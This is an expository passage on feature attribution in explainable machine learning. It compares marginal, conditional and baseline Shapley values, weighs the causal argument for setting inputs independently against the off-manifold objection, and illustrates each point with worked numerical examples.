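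Image methods often replace pixels with zeros or grey. Others blur part of the picture, but Covert and colleagues argue that this does not fully remove it, since a large object such as a mountain can remain recognizable. They make a similar criticism of LIME for tables, where the replacement depends on the original value's bin. FIDO-CA uses a generative model to fill the gap with pixels that are plausible given the rest of the picture, which approximates conditional replacement.

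### Searching for a different output

Counterfactual search starts with the desired output and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ c

Here d measures the distance between the original inputs x and the altered inputs x′, and c is the required output. Suppose a lender approves households with a predicted income of at least 30, and household B's predicted income is 25. Three more years of schooling would raise the prediction to 31, and so would two more appliances, so the answer depends on which change is smaller under d.

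The search chooses the new values without using a data distribution, unless the analyst adds one. Many distances add up the changes to the separate inputs. Under such a distance, raising schooling and appliances together always counts as a larger change than raising schooling alone, even if the two nearly always rise together in real households. The search therefore tends to select changes that break the dependence between inputs.

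*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes counterfactual explanations from attributions, which divide one prediction into a contribution from each input. Both usually involve running the model on inputs that no real case had.

### Shapley attributions

Replacing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter only together. For example, if a model outputs the middle reading of three thermometers and all three agree, replacing any one reading doesn't change the output. Shapley attributions avoid this problem by replacing every possible subset of the inputs.

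The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. A value function v(S) gives the amount that each group S of players could win on its own. For a predictor with n inputs, the players are the inputs, and v(S) is the output when the analyst keeps the inputs in S and replaces the rest. The attribution for input i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

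The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all n! orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in output from keeping i as well as S. So φ_i is the change in output from revealing input i, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be revealed one by one.

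The attributions always add up to v(all inputs) − v(no inputs). Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, list this as one of four requirements that together single out the Shapley formula. The others are that players who contribute identically get identical shares, that a player who never changes v gets nothing, and that the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. But these requirements apply to a game whose v is already given. They don't determine how to construct v from a predictor, and there are two main ways to do it:

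v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)] (marginal)

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] (conditional)

In both, x_S stands for the kept inputs and X_rest for the others.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, now the best-known Shapley method. They define it with the conditional expectation, then replace that with the marginal expectation by assuming that the features are independent. They note that if the predictor is also linear, one can replace the missing inputs with their averages.

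They also found a connection with LIME. A linear regression on the 1s and 0s that record which inputs are kept yields the Shapley values if it gives each subset the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. This is useful because the number of subsets doubles with each input and passes a million at 20, and the regression can work from a sample of them. The resulting algorithm, Kernel SHAP, fills in the missing inputs from other cases in the data and averages the outputs. It therefore computes the marginal version of a quantity that the same paper defines as conditional.

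Both versions are still in use under the same name. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) kept the conditional definition and aimed to approximate it more accurately. Covert and colleagues report that marginal replacement is the default in the SHAP software. The package shapr estimates conditional values instead, according to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025). Two analysts can therefore report different "Shapley values" for the same prediction even if both calculate them correctly. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the marginal results biased when features are dependent, which is true if the analyst wants to estimate conditional values.

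The version of TreeSHAP that uses training counts lies between marginal and conditional replacement. Covert and colleagues describe it as a rough approximation to conditional replacement. But Friedman had already proposed the same rule as a quick way to compute partial dependence, which is a marginal average. In the earlier tree that splits on schooling and then on refrigerators, the correct description depends on which feature is known.

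Marginal replacement methods differ in how much of the data's distribution they preserve. Kernel SHAP takes all the missing inputs from the same case, which keeps the dependences among them. Quantitative Input Influence, another Shapley method, draws each missing input separately, which breaks those dependences too. A version of the Interactions Method for Explanation draws each input uniformly from its whole range, so it also ignores how common each value is.

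### A worked example with two correlated inputs

Suppose two inputs, x1 and x2, are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. The predictor is f = 3·x1 + x2, and the case to explain is x = (1, 1), where the output is 4. Under marginal replacement, a missing input averages 0. Under conditional replacement, it averages 0.8 times the value of the remaining input.

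| Inputs kept | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 3 | 3 + 0.8 = 3.8 |
| Second only | 1 | 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

Two inputs can be revealed in two orders. In the marginal version, revealing the first input adds 3 in either order and revealing the second adds 1, so the attributions are (3, 1). In the conditional version, the first input adds 3.8 if it is revealed first, but only 4 − 3.4 = 0.6 if it is revealed second, because the second input has already provided most of the same information. Its average is 2.2. The second input adds 3.4 or 0.2, which averages 1.8. Both pairs of attributions sum to 4, but the inputs look almost equally important in the conditional version.

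The same steps work for any weights β1 and β2, any correlation ρ and any case (x1, x2). The conditional values are

v({1}) = β1·x1 + ρ·β2·x1

v({2}) = β2·x2 + ρ·β1·x2

v({1, 2}) = β1·x1 + β2·x2

and v is 0 when no inputs are kept. Averaging the two orders gives

φ1 = ½·v({1}) + ½·[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

= ½·(β1·x1 + ρ·β2·x1) + ½·(β1·x1 − ρ·β1·x2)

= β1·x1 + (ρ/2)·(β2·x1 − β1·x2)

The first term, β1·x1, is the marginal attribution. The second is the attribution that conditional replacement moves from one input to the other, since φ2 equals β2·x2 minus the same amount.

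If the two inputs of a linear model with weights β1 and β2 are perfectly correlated and both equal t, conditional replacement attributes (β1 + β2)·t/2 to each, whatever the separate weights are. It therefore gives every predictor of the form a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2 the same attributions, t/2 and t/2. Marginal replacement gives a·t and (1 − a)·t, which depend on how training happened to divide the weight between the inputs.

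If β2 = 0, the predictor ignores the second input, but that input still gets an attribution of (ρ/2)·β1·x2, which would be 1.2 in the example. This does not violate Shapley's rule about players who contribute nothing, because knowing the second input changes the expected value of the first and therefore changes v.

The formula shows that correlation splits the credit between correlated inputs for some input values but not others. Chen and colleagues conclude from their simulations that it does split the credit, which is true at (1, 1). At (1, −1), an unusual combination when the correlation is 0.8, conditional replacement moves the attributions further apart, from the marginal values of (3, −1) to (4.6, −2.6). Knowing only that the first input is 1 makes the second likely to be positive, so learning that it is −1 changes the expected output more than it would under marginal replacement.

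At (3, 1), β2·x1 equals β1·x2, so no attribution shifts between the features and both versions give Shapley values of (9, 1). Sarpong and Commey write that the two versions yield different Shapley values whenever the features are not mutually independent. That claim is too strong for individual inputs, since the Shapley values agree here even though the value functions differ.

### One reference case or many

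A third value function fills in the missing inputs from a single reference case r:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest)

Baseline Shapley replaces input values with those of a fixed reference, such as all zeros or the average of each input. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) names the method and proves that it is the only one that satisfies a certain set of axioms. *Explaining Risks* (2025) uses it for financial models because it preserves more of the desired axioms than other versions.

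The choice of reference determines which difference in output the attributions explain. With a single reference r, they add up to f(x) − f(r). With marginal replacement, they add up to the difference between f(x) and the average output over the data. *The Explanation Game* (2019) connects the two by expressing the marginal game as an average of games with one reference each. Shapley values are additive across games, so an analyst can get the marginal attributions by computing attributions against many references drawn from the data and averaging them.

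For a linear predictor, using the feature averages as a single reference gives input i the same attribution as averaging over the data, β_i·(x_i − μ_i), where β_i is the input's coefficient and μ_i is its average. For other predictors, the two results can differ. Suppose f = x1² + x2, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1. At x1 = 1, the first input's attribution is 1 with a reference of 0, but 0 when averaged over the data, because the average of x1² is 1.

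With a single reference, any input whose value matches the reference (x_i = r_i) also gets an attribution of 0, however much the predictor relies on it, because replacing it changes nothing. The reference itself may also be impossible. For example, when separate 0/1 columns record a household's region, the "average household" has fractional values in those columns, which no real household can have.

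Even a real household makes an imperfect reference, since most subsets combine some of its values with some from the household under explanation. This breaks dependence for the same reason that marginal replacement does. Researchers have developed accumulated local effects, conditional permutation and retraining to avoid the problem, but most of the common methods have it:

| Method | What it replaces | Where the new values come from | Does it break dependence? |
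|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | One input, in every case | A range of values the analyst chooses | Yes |
| ICE | One input, in one case at a time | A range of values the analyst chooses | Yes |
| Permutation importance | One input, in every case | The same column, shuffled | Yes |
| LIME for tables | Any number of inputs in one case | Separate random draws for each input | Yes, among all inputs |
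| Occlusion | One input or image patch | A fixed value | Yes |
| Counterfactual search | Whichever inputs the search changes | The search itself | Usually, unless the analyst adds a constraint |
| Baseline Shapley | Every subset of inputs | One reference case | Yes |
| Marginal Shapley (Kernel SHAP) | Every subset of inputs | Other cases in the data | Yes, between kept and replaced inputs |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Subsets of inputs | Separate draws from each column | Yes, also among replaced inputs |
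| TreeSHAP with training counts | Every subset of inputs | Branch counts saved in the trees | Partly |
| Conditional Shapley | Every subset of inputs | The distribution given the kept inputs | No, if the estimate of that distribution is accurate |

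## The argument for setting inputs independently

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement and used marginal replacement only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal replacement. Their argument, which comes from the theory of causation, is the standard defence of setting some inputs while ignoring how the features depend on one another.

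### Four premises

Janzing and colleagues ask why a predictor's output for one case differs from its average output, f(x) − E[f(X)]. Their case for using marginal replacement to compute v(S), the value function in the Shapley formula, has four premises:

1. The thing to explain is the number that the predictor returns, not the real-world quantity that this number estimates.
2. The values entered into the predictor cause that number.
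3. An input is distinct from the feature it records, so an analyst can change the input without changing the feature.
4. Inside the program, no input causes another.

It follows that when someone sets the inputs in S, the remaining inputs keep the joint distribution that they have across real cases. If Y is the predictor's output, its average after the intervention is

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

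and the right-hand side is the marginal expectation.

For example, if an analyst enters 12 in the poverty predictor's schooling field for every household, the distribution of the possessions field stays the same. Conditional replacement would change that distribution, even though nobody's actual schooling has changed.

Janzing and colleagues point out that the only causal fact the argument needs is that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program that uses its inputs. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how schooling and possessions are related. One may cause the other, or both may depend on the parents' wealth.

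The argument has had some influence. Janzing and colleagues note that SHAP's software for tree-based predictors has since switched to marginal replacement. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) adopts their definition under the name "interventional SHAP".

### Hiring at a moving company

Janzing and colleagues themselves say that all of these ideas are at least implicit in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* by Datta, Sen and Zick (2016). Its example is a moving company that uses a program to screen applicants. The program's inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. The program approves 20% of women. When an analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, the number of women approved stays the same. Randomizing the weight-lifting entry instead raises women's hiring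 by 20%.

So the program uses lifting ability and not gender, though both are associated with its decisions. The difference could matter in court, because an employer accused of discrimination might defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

Datta and colleagues define the influence of input i as

Q(X) − Q(X with input i redrawn)

where Q is some summary of the program's decisions, such as one applicant's chance of approval or the gap in approval rates between men and women. The redrawn value comes from the input's overall distribution, whatever the other inputs are.

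Redrawing one input at a time often has no effect. On a standard data set for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, Datta and colleagues found that for more than half of 19,537 people, no single input had any influence on the classification. They therefore also redraw sets of inputs and combine the results with the Shapley formula. The original definition draws a set's new values together from their joint distribution, as Janzing and colleagues do. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, instead describe the method as drawing each replaced input separately, which is a common description.

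### A predictor that ignores one of its inputs

Marginal and conditional replacement disagree most plainly about inputs that a predictor never uses. In Janzing and colleagues' example, two features are always equal, and they are both 0 or both 1 with probability 1/2 each. The predictor returns the first input:

f(x1, x2) = x1

For the case (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide between the inputs.

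| Inputs kept | v, conditional | v, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when the analyst keeps the second input alone. Under conditional replacement, a 1 in the second input means that the first must be 1 too, so the average output is 1. Under marginal replacement, the first input still averages 1/2. The second input's attribution is

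φ2 = ½·[v({2}) − v(none)] + ½·[v({1, 2}) − v({1})]

which comes to ½·(1 − ½) + ½·(1 − 1) = 1/4 with conditional replacement and ½·(½ − ½) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0 with marginal replacement. The first input gets the remainder, 1/4 or 1/2.

The sensitivity axiom, also known as the dummy axiom, rules out giving 1/4 to the second input. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi call an input a dummy if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other inputs have. The axiom requires every dummy to get zero attribution. They argue that conditional Shapley values could mislead a fairness audit. Even if a lender has made sure its program ignores a sensitive feature, the feature may get a large attribution, and the auditor may conclude that the program uses it.

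Sundararajan and Najmi also found the problem in a real model. They fitted a lasso regression to ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients, and it gave seven of the ten inputs a weight of zero. Conditional Shapley values gave nonzero attributions to all seven. Part of this may come from estimating conditional averages with so few patients. When no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, Sundararajan and Najmi's basic estimator gives all ten inputs the same attribution, whatever the model is. Janzing and colleagues' example has no such estimation error, since its probabilities are exact.

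The axiom is less neutral than it looks, because it applies to the predictor f, whereas Shapley's own rule about players who contribute nothing applies only to v. *Null importance* (2026) notes more generally that the meaning of a zero attribution depends entirely on the choice of value function. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives a weaker axiom, which requires a zero only when an input affects neither the predictor's output nor the probability of the case. In the example, changing the second input from 1 to 0 turns a common case into one that never occurs, so the weaker axiom allows the 1/4.

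The stronger axiom requires the predictor f(x1, x2) = x2 to have attributions 0 and 1/2, the opposite of those for f(x1, x2) = x1, even though the two predictors give the same outputs in every real case. Someone who wants to know which of the entered numbers the program uses can accept this, but someone who cares only about the program's behaviour on real cases has no reason to. The axiom therefore adds little support to the premise that the program's output is the thing to explain, because the axiom's appeal depends on that premise.

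### Experiments with linear predictors

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions numerically. They used linear predictors, f(x) = α0 + Σ αj·xj, for which

f(x) − E[f(X)] = Σ αj·(xj − E[Xj])

and they took each term of the sum as the correct attribution for that input.

Two of the experiments used simulated, normally distributed features with random covariances. One had three inputs, one of which had zero weight, and the other had ten, three of which had zero weight. Each of the 1,000 runs of the three-input experiment used new weights, new covariances and a new case to explain.

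The third experiment used smartphone recordings of people's daily activities, with 561 features and 10,299 cases. In each of 1,000 runs, Janzing and colleagues picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three, and explained its output for a randomly chosen case. They report that marginal attributions were closer to the correct values than conditional ones were, and were most precise for inputs whose weight was zero.

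This comparison was almost certain to favor marginal replacement, because for a linear predictor its attributions equal αj·(xj − E[Xj]), apart from the error in estimating E[Xj] from a sample. With 1,000 randomly sampled cases, the resulting error in the attribution is typically αj times about 3% of the feature's standard deviation. This error is zero when αj is zero, which explains the very precise results.

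Conditional attributions differ from this standard by definition, so more data would not remove the difference. A critic who took the conditional values as correct could run the same experiments and find the same amount of error in marginal replacement. In the smartphone experiment, some of the measured difference also comes from estimating the conditional distribution, which Janzing and colleagues did by giving more weight to similar cases. The experiments are useful evidence that the choice matters on real data, but the case for marginal replacement has to rest on the premises.

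### What counts as a cause of an output

Philosophers have reached a similar position from a general account of causation. According to James Woodward, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y or its probabilities while every other variable in the set stays fixed. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) applies this definition to the inputs of machine-learning models. In his example, a bank rejects Sara's loan application on the advice of a model. Her income was a cause of the model's result if the result would have been better with an income 4,000 higher and the same age, savings, address, marital status and debt.

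Under this definition, testing whether an input is a direct cause requires holding the other inputs fixed. If savings rose along with income, a change in the output could be due to either. So an analyst who wants to know whether income is a direct cause has to vary it independently of savings.

Some inputs affect the output only in combination. In another version of the example, the model changes its output if Sara earns 4,000 more and is also married, but neither change is enough alone. Baron handles this by letting one variable in Woodward's definition stand for a group of inputs. Income and marital status together are then a cause, and each one is part of that cause.

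Woodward's definition supports setting inputs separately but doesn't support any particular average. It requires only that some possible value would change the output, so it gives a yes or no for each input or group. Assigning each input a number requires further choices, including which replacement values to use and how to weight them.

Buijsman's *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (2022) also starts from Woodward and points out that causation in a program can run opposite to causation in the world. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, not the reverse. But if a program calculates a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, the shadow length entered is a cause of the height returned. This is why Janzing and colleagues insist that Y is the output of a program rather than a property of the world. An attribution for the shadow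 length is correct as an account of the program, but not of what determines a flagpole's actual height.

Baron takes the framework to assume that its variables are statistically independent, so he recommends grouping inputs that depend on one another. If every input depends on every other, only one group remains, and whenever a change to it alters the output, every input counts as part of the cause. Such an explanation would not help an applicant who suspects that the model used her race.

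The recommendation seems unnecessary when the dependence is only statistical. Woodward's definition applies only if someone can change one variable while the others stay fixed, and correlation doesn't prevent that. The moving company's analyst could randomise the gender entries without changing the weight-lifting entries, even though the two were correlated.

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) calls a set of variables causally independent if setting some of them never changes the values of the others. Following earlier work, it describes an image classifier with a causal diagram of depth two, in which outside factors determine the pixels, the pixels determine the output, and no arrow runs from one pixel to another.

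The pixels of a photograph are strongly correlated, because photographs show objects. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) defend causal independence as an accurate description of images, not just a convenient approximation. Covering part of a picture disrupts correlations in the data but doesn't change any of the uncovered pixels. They use photographs partly covered by random patches of colour, and argue that each is a perfectly valid image, much like a photograph in which something blocks part of the subject. This defence is stronger for pictures than for tables of data about people, where setting inputs independently can produce records that must be mistakes, such as a newborn with a pension.

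### Disputes about the premises

Some writers associate marginal replacement with an assumption that Janzing and colleagues' argument doesn't need. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) equates marginal replacement with an intervention in a causal diagram where no feature depends on another. Sarpong and Commey likewise say that causal uses of it rest on an implicit assumption that people can intervene on the features independently.

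Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021), in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, explicitly assume for their method that no input feature causes another and that all correlations come from unknown outside causes. They admit that this loses some generality, but justify it by arguing that the real causal relations are usually unknown.

If schooling affects possessions, that assumption is false, but marginal replacement still gives the correct average output after someone changes the value entered for schooling. Biradar and colleagues themselves note that Janzing and colleagues can take no position on how the features affect one another because they distinguish the features from the inputs.

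*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) makes the opposite modelling choice. In its running example, the first feature affects the output both directly and through the second feature, and the proposed method counts both effects. For most programs, the first feature's effect on the second occurs in the world, not in the code. The method therefore concerns changes to the person or thing described, which is a different question from which numbers the program uses.

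It is harder to say why the inputs that the analyst doesn't set should follow the distribution of the whole population. If the analyst retypes the schooling field for a single household, the possessions field keeps that household's own value. Janzing and colleagues use the population only because they are explaining how an output differs from the average. Datta and colleagues allow other comparisons. To explain why person A got a different decision from person B, they suggest replacing A's values with B's. Their general definition lets the analyst choose the source of the replacement values to suit the question.

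Because of this comparison, marginal attributions also partly describe the population. Suppose f = x1 + x2, with two independent features that are each either 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%. Their averages are 1.9 and 1.1, so at (2, 2) the attributions are 0.1 and 0.9, although the two inputs affect the output identically. Sundararajan and Najmi give a general version of this example and count it as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average contributes more to the difference between the output and the average output. Their reply is convincing for the question they ask, but it means that the same household could get a different explanation from the same program if the comparison group changed, so users need to know what the group is.

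Finally, someone could accept all four premises and still want conditional attributions. The premises imply that marginal replacement gives the average output after an intervention, but not that an explanation should report the effects of interventions. Kumar and colleagues describe a continuing debate about "indirect influence", in which some researchers want to credit an unused input if it is a proxy for one that the predictor does use. For them, v(S) should measure what can be inferred about the output from the inputs in S. The causal argument shows that this isn't the effect of an input on the program, but not that it is a bad thing to measure.

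### Inputs computed from other inputs

The premise that no input causes another holds for a trained function considered alone, because changing one number in its input list doesn't alter the others. In practice, though, other code often prepares that list, for example by computing an age from a date of birth. If the "program" includes this code, some of the predictor's inputs do cause others.

Kumar and colleagues give an example with three features. The first two are normally distributed with mean 0, and an engineer adds their product, X3 = X1·X2, as the third. To compute v({1, 2}) by marginal replacement, an analyst keeps x1 and x2 and replaces the third input with products from other cases. For a case with inputs (2, 3, 6), the analyst might query the predictor at (2, 3, −1). Kumar and colleagues object that the training data contained nothing like this input, yet the predictor's output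 there will affect the explanation.

Suppose the first two features are independent and the quantity to predict is their product. One predictor might simply return the third input, while another multiplies the first two and ignores the third. Both are always right on real cases. Their marginal Shapley attributions at (2, 3, 6), where the average output is 0, are very different:

| What the analyst sets | First input | Second input | Product column |
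|---|---|---|---|
| All three columns, predictor returns x3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| All three columns, predictor returns x1·x2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only the first two, with the product recomputed, either predictor | 3 | 3 | none |

In the last row, the analyst explains the whole pipeline, F(x1, x2) = f(x1, x2, x1·x2), instead of f. This is the natural reply on behalf of Janzing and colleagues, whose argument applies to any program and therefore to F. The raw inputs of F don't cause one another. Changing x1 now changes the product column too, as it would when the system is in use. The two predictors get the same attributions because the pipeline computes the same function with either one.

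But the analyst loses some information this way. An engineer who wants to know whether the product column was worth adding has to distinguish the two predictors, which requires setting the third input separately. The attributions for f and for F are each correct for the function they describe, so an explanation should state which one it covers.

Grouping is usually simpler for one-hot codes. Suppose half of all households live in the north, a quarter in the south and a quarter in the east. A linear predictor adds 10 for the north, 6 for the south and 2 for the east. For a northern household, the marginal attributions of the three columns are 10 × (1 − 1/2) = 5, 6 × (0 − 1/4) = −1.5 and 2 × (0 − 1/4) = −0.5.

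Subtracting 6 from each regional weight and adding 6 to the predictor's constant term changes no real prediction, because every household lives in exactly one region. The weights are now 4, 0 and −4, and the attributions are 2, 0 and 1. An analyst who reported the columns separately would say before the change that not living in the east lowered the estimate, and after it that not living there raised the estimate.

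The attributions add up to 3 with either set of weights. An analyst who always keeps or replaces the three columns together gets a single attribution of 3 for region, and never creates a household that lives in two regions or in none. Biradar and colleagues criticise SHAP for giving each one-hot column its own weight, and their method gives one weight to the whole feature.

Grouping doesn't work as well for the product column, which depends on both of the other inputs. Baron requires each input to belong to exactly one group, so that each group can change while the others stay fixed. Grouping the product with both x1 and x2 therefore puts all three in one group, which gets the whole attribution of 6. Recomputing the product from the raw inputs is more informative because it gives x1 and x2 separate attributions.

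It isn't always obvious where the program begins. Chockler and Halpern imagine two pixels with separate power supplies, wired so that the second turns off when the first lights up. A classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is lit. When both have power, only the first is lit, and existing tools would name that pixel as the explanation. But if the first pixel lost power, the second would light up and the label would stay the same.

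Chockler and Halpern conclude that good explanations will have to take such links into account, but whether this is true depends on which system the analyst is explaining. The classifier receives only the two brightness values, and someone could feed it a file in which both pixels are dark. If the system also includes the display, its inputs are two power settings, and cutting power to the first pixel has no effect on the label.

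Similar links can exist within a model. Chockler and colleagues warn that causal independence may not hold for concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an image and then a label from those concepts. An analyst who sets the concepts one at a time may get inaccurate results if the model represents some of them as causes of others.

Sometimes the predictor has no output at all for a combination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) has an example with three inputs: gender, whether a person has good credit (c), and whether the person has failed a check (cf). The equation

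cf = check·(1 − c)

means that only people with bad credit can fail, and the model is undefined for someone with good credit and a failed check. Marginal replacement gives that combination a weight of 0.5 × 0.275, or about 0.14. A single undefined output makes the average undefined, and in this example it leaves the Shapley values undefined too.

An analyst could avoid the undefined combination by treating c and check as the raw inputs and computing cf from them. But when c is 1, cf is 0 whatever the value of check, so the analyst can't infer check from the three inputs for people with good credit. The analyst would need another source for it, or an assumption about how often such people would fail.

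Recomputing columns removes only the combinations that the pipeline could never produce. A date of birth and a graduation date are both raw inputs, and no code computes one from the other. All four premises hold for them, so under the argument an analyst may set the graduation date earlier than the date of birth.

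## The off-manifold objection: queries about cases that cannot occur

Someone who accepts Janzing and colleagues' argument may query a predictor about a person who graduated before being born. Critics usually agree that the predictor will return an output caused by the entered values, but they object that this output doesn't belong in an explanation of the predictor's outputs for real people.

The objection rests on a principle: if two predictors give the same output for every case that can arise, they should get the same explanation for each of those cases. Marginal replacement violates it. In Mase and colleagues' example with three yes-or-no features, the predictor f = x1 · x2 · (1 − x3) returns 1 only at (1, 1, 0), the one combination that never occurs. To explain f at (1, 1, 1), an analyst using marginal replacement finds

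v({1}) = v({2}) = 1/7 and v({1, 2}) = 3/7

with v equal to 0 for every other set of kept inputs. The Shapley formula turns these values into attributions of 2/21, 2/21 and −4/21. A predictor that always returns 0 agrees with f on every real case, but its attributions are all 0.

This problem arises even though f is reliable at (1, 1, 0), where its known formula always returns 1. Liu and Ungar (2021), in *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations*, distinguish the two problems with a medical example. Suppose a model predicts mortality from height, weight and body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by height squared. Changing only the BMI input takes the model outside its training data, where it may behave erratically. Liu and Ungar also argue that the resulting importance score loses its meaning, because nobody's BMI can change while their height and weight stay the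 same. A better model might fix the erratic behaviour, but it would not make the question about BMI any more meaningful. They call explanations that respect such links "cotenable", a term from the philosophy of conditionals.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, argue that a model is characterised mainly by its behaviour on the data manifold. They point out that a predictor can match the true relationship in every real case and still have very different Shapley values from those of the true relationship. Blöbaum and Minorics had earlier worked with Janzing on the causal argument for marginal replacement. They still think intervening is the right way to fix a feature's value, but they now want to confine the queries to the data manifold.

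### Rare, unobserved and impossible combinations

The objection's strength depends on why a combination is missing from the data. Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so a survey of 10,000 households must miss at least 99% of them. Some of the missing combinations belong to real households that the surveyors never visited. Officials built the predictor to estimate the incomes of such households, so querying it about them is reasonable.

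Some real people have rare combinations of features, and the predictor's output matters to them. The objection to using these combinations is that the explanation may give them too much weight. In the earlier group of 100 households, only 10% of those with less schooling owned a refrigerator. When an analyst holds schooling at the lower level and uses marginal replacement, refrigerator owners get a weight of 38%, their share of all the households. The explanation then describes a population in which households with less schooling own refrigerators almost four times as often as they really do.

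An explanation of real cases should give no weight to impossible combinations of feature values. A person who is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 60 kilograms has a BMI of about 18.5, so no survey, however large, will find such a person with a BMI of 40.

An analyst can't tell from the data alone whether a missing combination of feature values is impossible or just wasn't sampled. A table without newborn pensioners looks the same whether none exist or the survey missed them. To tell the difference, the analyst has to know how the features were defined and recorded.

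### Measuring the distance from real cases

For features with a roughly normal distribution, the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is, taking correlation into account. If two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the squared distance is

d² = (x1² − 2ρ·x1·x2 + x2²) / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9, the point (2, 2) has a squared distance of 0.8 / 0.19, or about 4.2, while the point (2, −2) has a squared distance of 15.2 / 0.19 = 80. A check of one column at a time would pass both points, because 2 and −2 are both two standard deviations from the mean.

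Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9. The share of cases at least as far from the mean as a given point is exp(−d²/2), where d is the point's Mahalanobis distance from the mean. That share is about 12% for (2, 2) and about 4 in a billion billion for (2, −2). A case like (2, −2) is possible under the normal distribution, but nobody will ever meet one.

Marginal replacement easily generates such points. Among real cases whose first feature is 2, the second feature averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.44. If an analyst holds the first feature at 2 and draws the second from the whole population, about 69% of the draws fall more than three of those standard deviations from 1.8, compared with about 0.3% of real cases whose first feature is 2.

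Mahalanobis distance uses only averages, variances and correlations, so it can miss impossible cases. The "average household" has a distance of 0, the minimum, even though its fractional region columns make it impossible.

### Masked pictures and edited text

Analysts often test an image classifier by blacking out part of a picture. Chockler and colleagues defended this test by pointing out that a partly covered photograph is still a valid image, but a network trained on ordinary photographs may not treat the covered part as missing.

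In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested ResNet-50, a widely used network that slides filters across the image. As more patches went black, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". Once a quarter of the picture was black, its predictions were mostly unrelated to what remained visible. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, so the network was apparently treating the black squares as part of the scene.

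The choice of replacement colour also affected the explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight replacement colours and compared the regions it ranked highest. Changing the colour altered the explanation almost as much as choosing regions at random would have.

They had much less trouble with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. An analyst can leave patches out instead of painting over them. The transformer's answer usually stayed the same, and when it changed, the new answer was still related to the picture.

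Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly labels "tumor". Masking irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible. An attribution method that relied on this result would identify the irrelevant parts as the basis for the diagnosis.

Text has similar problems. *Noiser* (2025) warns that even small word substitutions can produce text unlike anything in a model's training data. More natural replacements don't necessarily help. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) tested five ways of removing random words from sentences, including hiding the words from the network and replacing them with a placeholder. They measured how accurately text classifiers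 still labelled the sentences. When they filled the gaps with words that a language model considered likely, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method. Hase and colleagues take a larger fall in accuracy as a sign of stranger input, but a plausible substitute can also lower accuracy by being evidence for the wrong label.

Few masked images or texts are impossible inputs. Anyone can hold a black card in front of a camera or send a message with a word missing. The objection about impossible cases therefore applies less well to images and text than to a table with columns for height, weight and BMI. The more pressing problem is that analysts want to attribute a change in the output to the loss of information, when the mask itself may have caused it.

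### Lost information or a strange input

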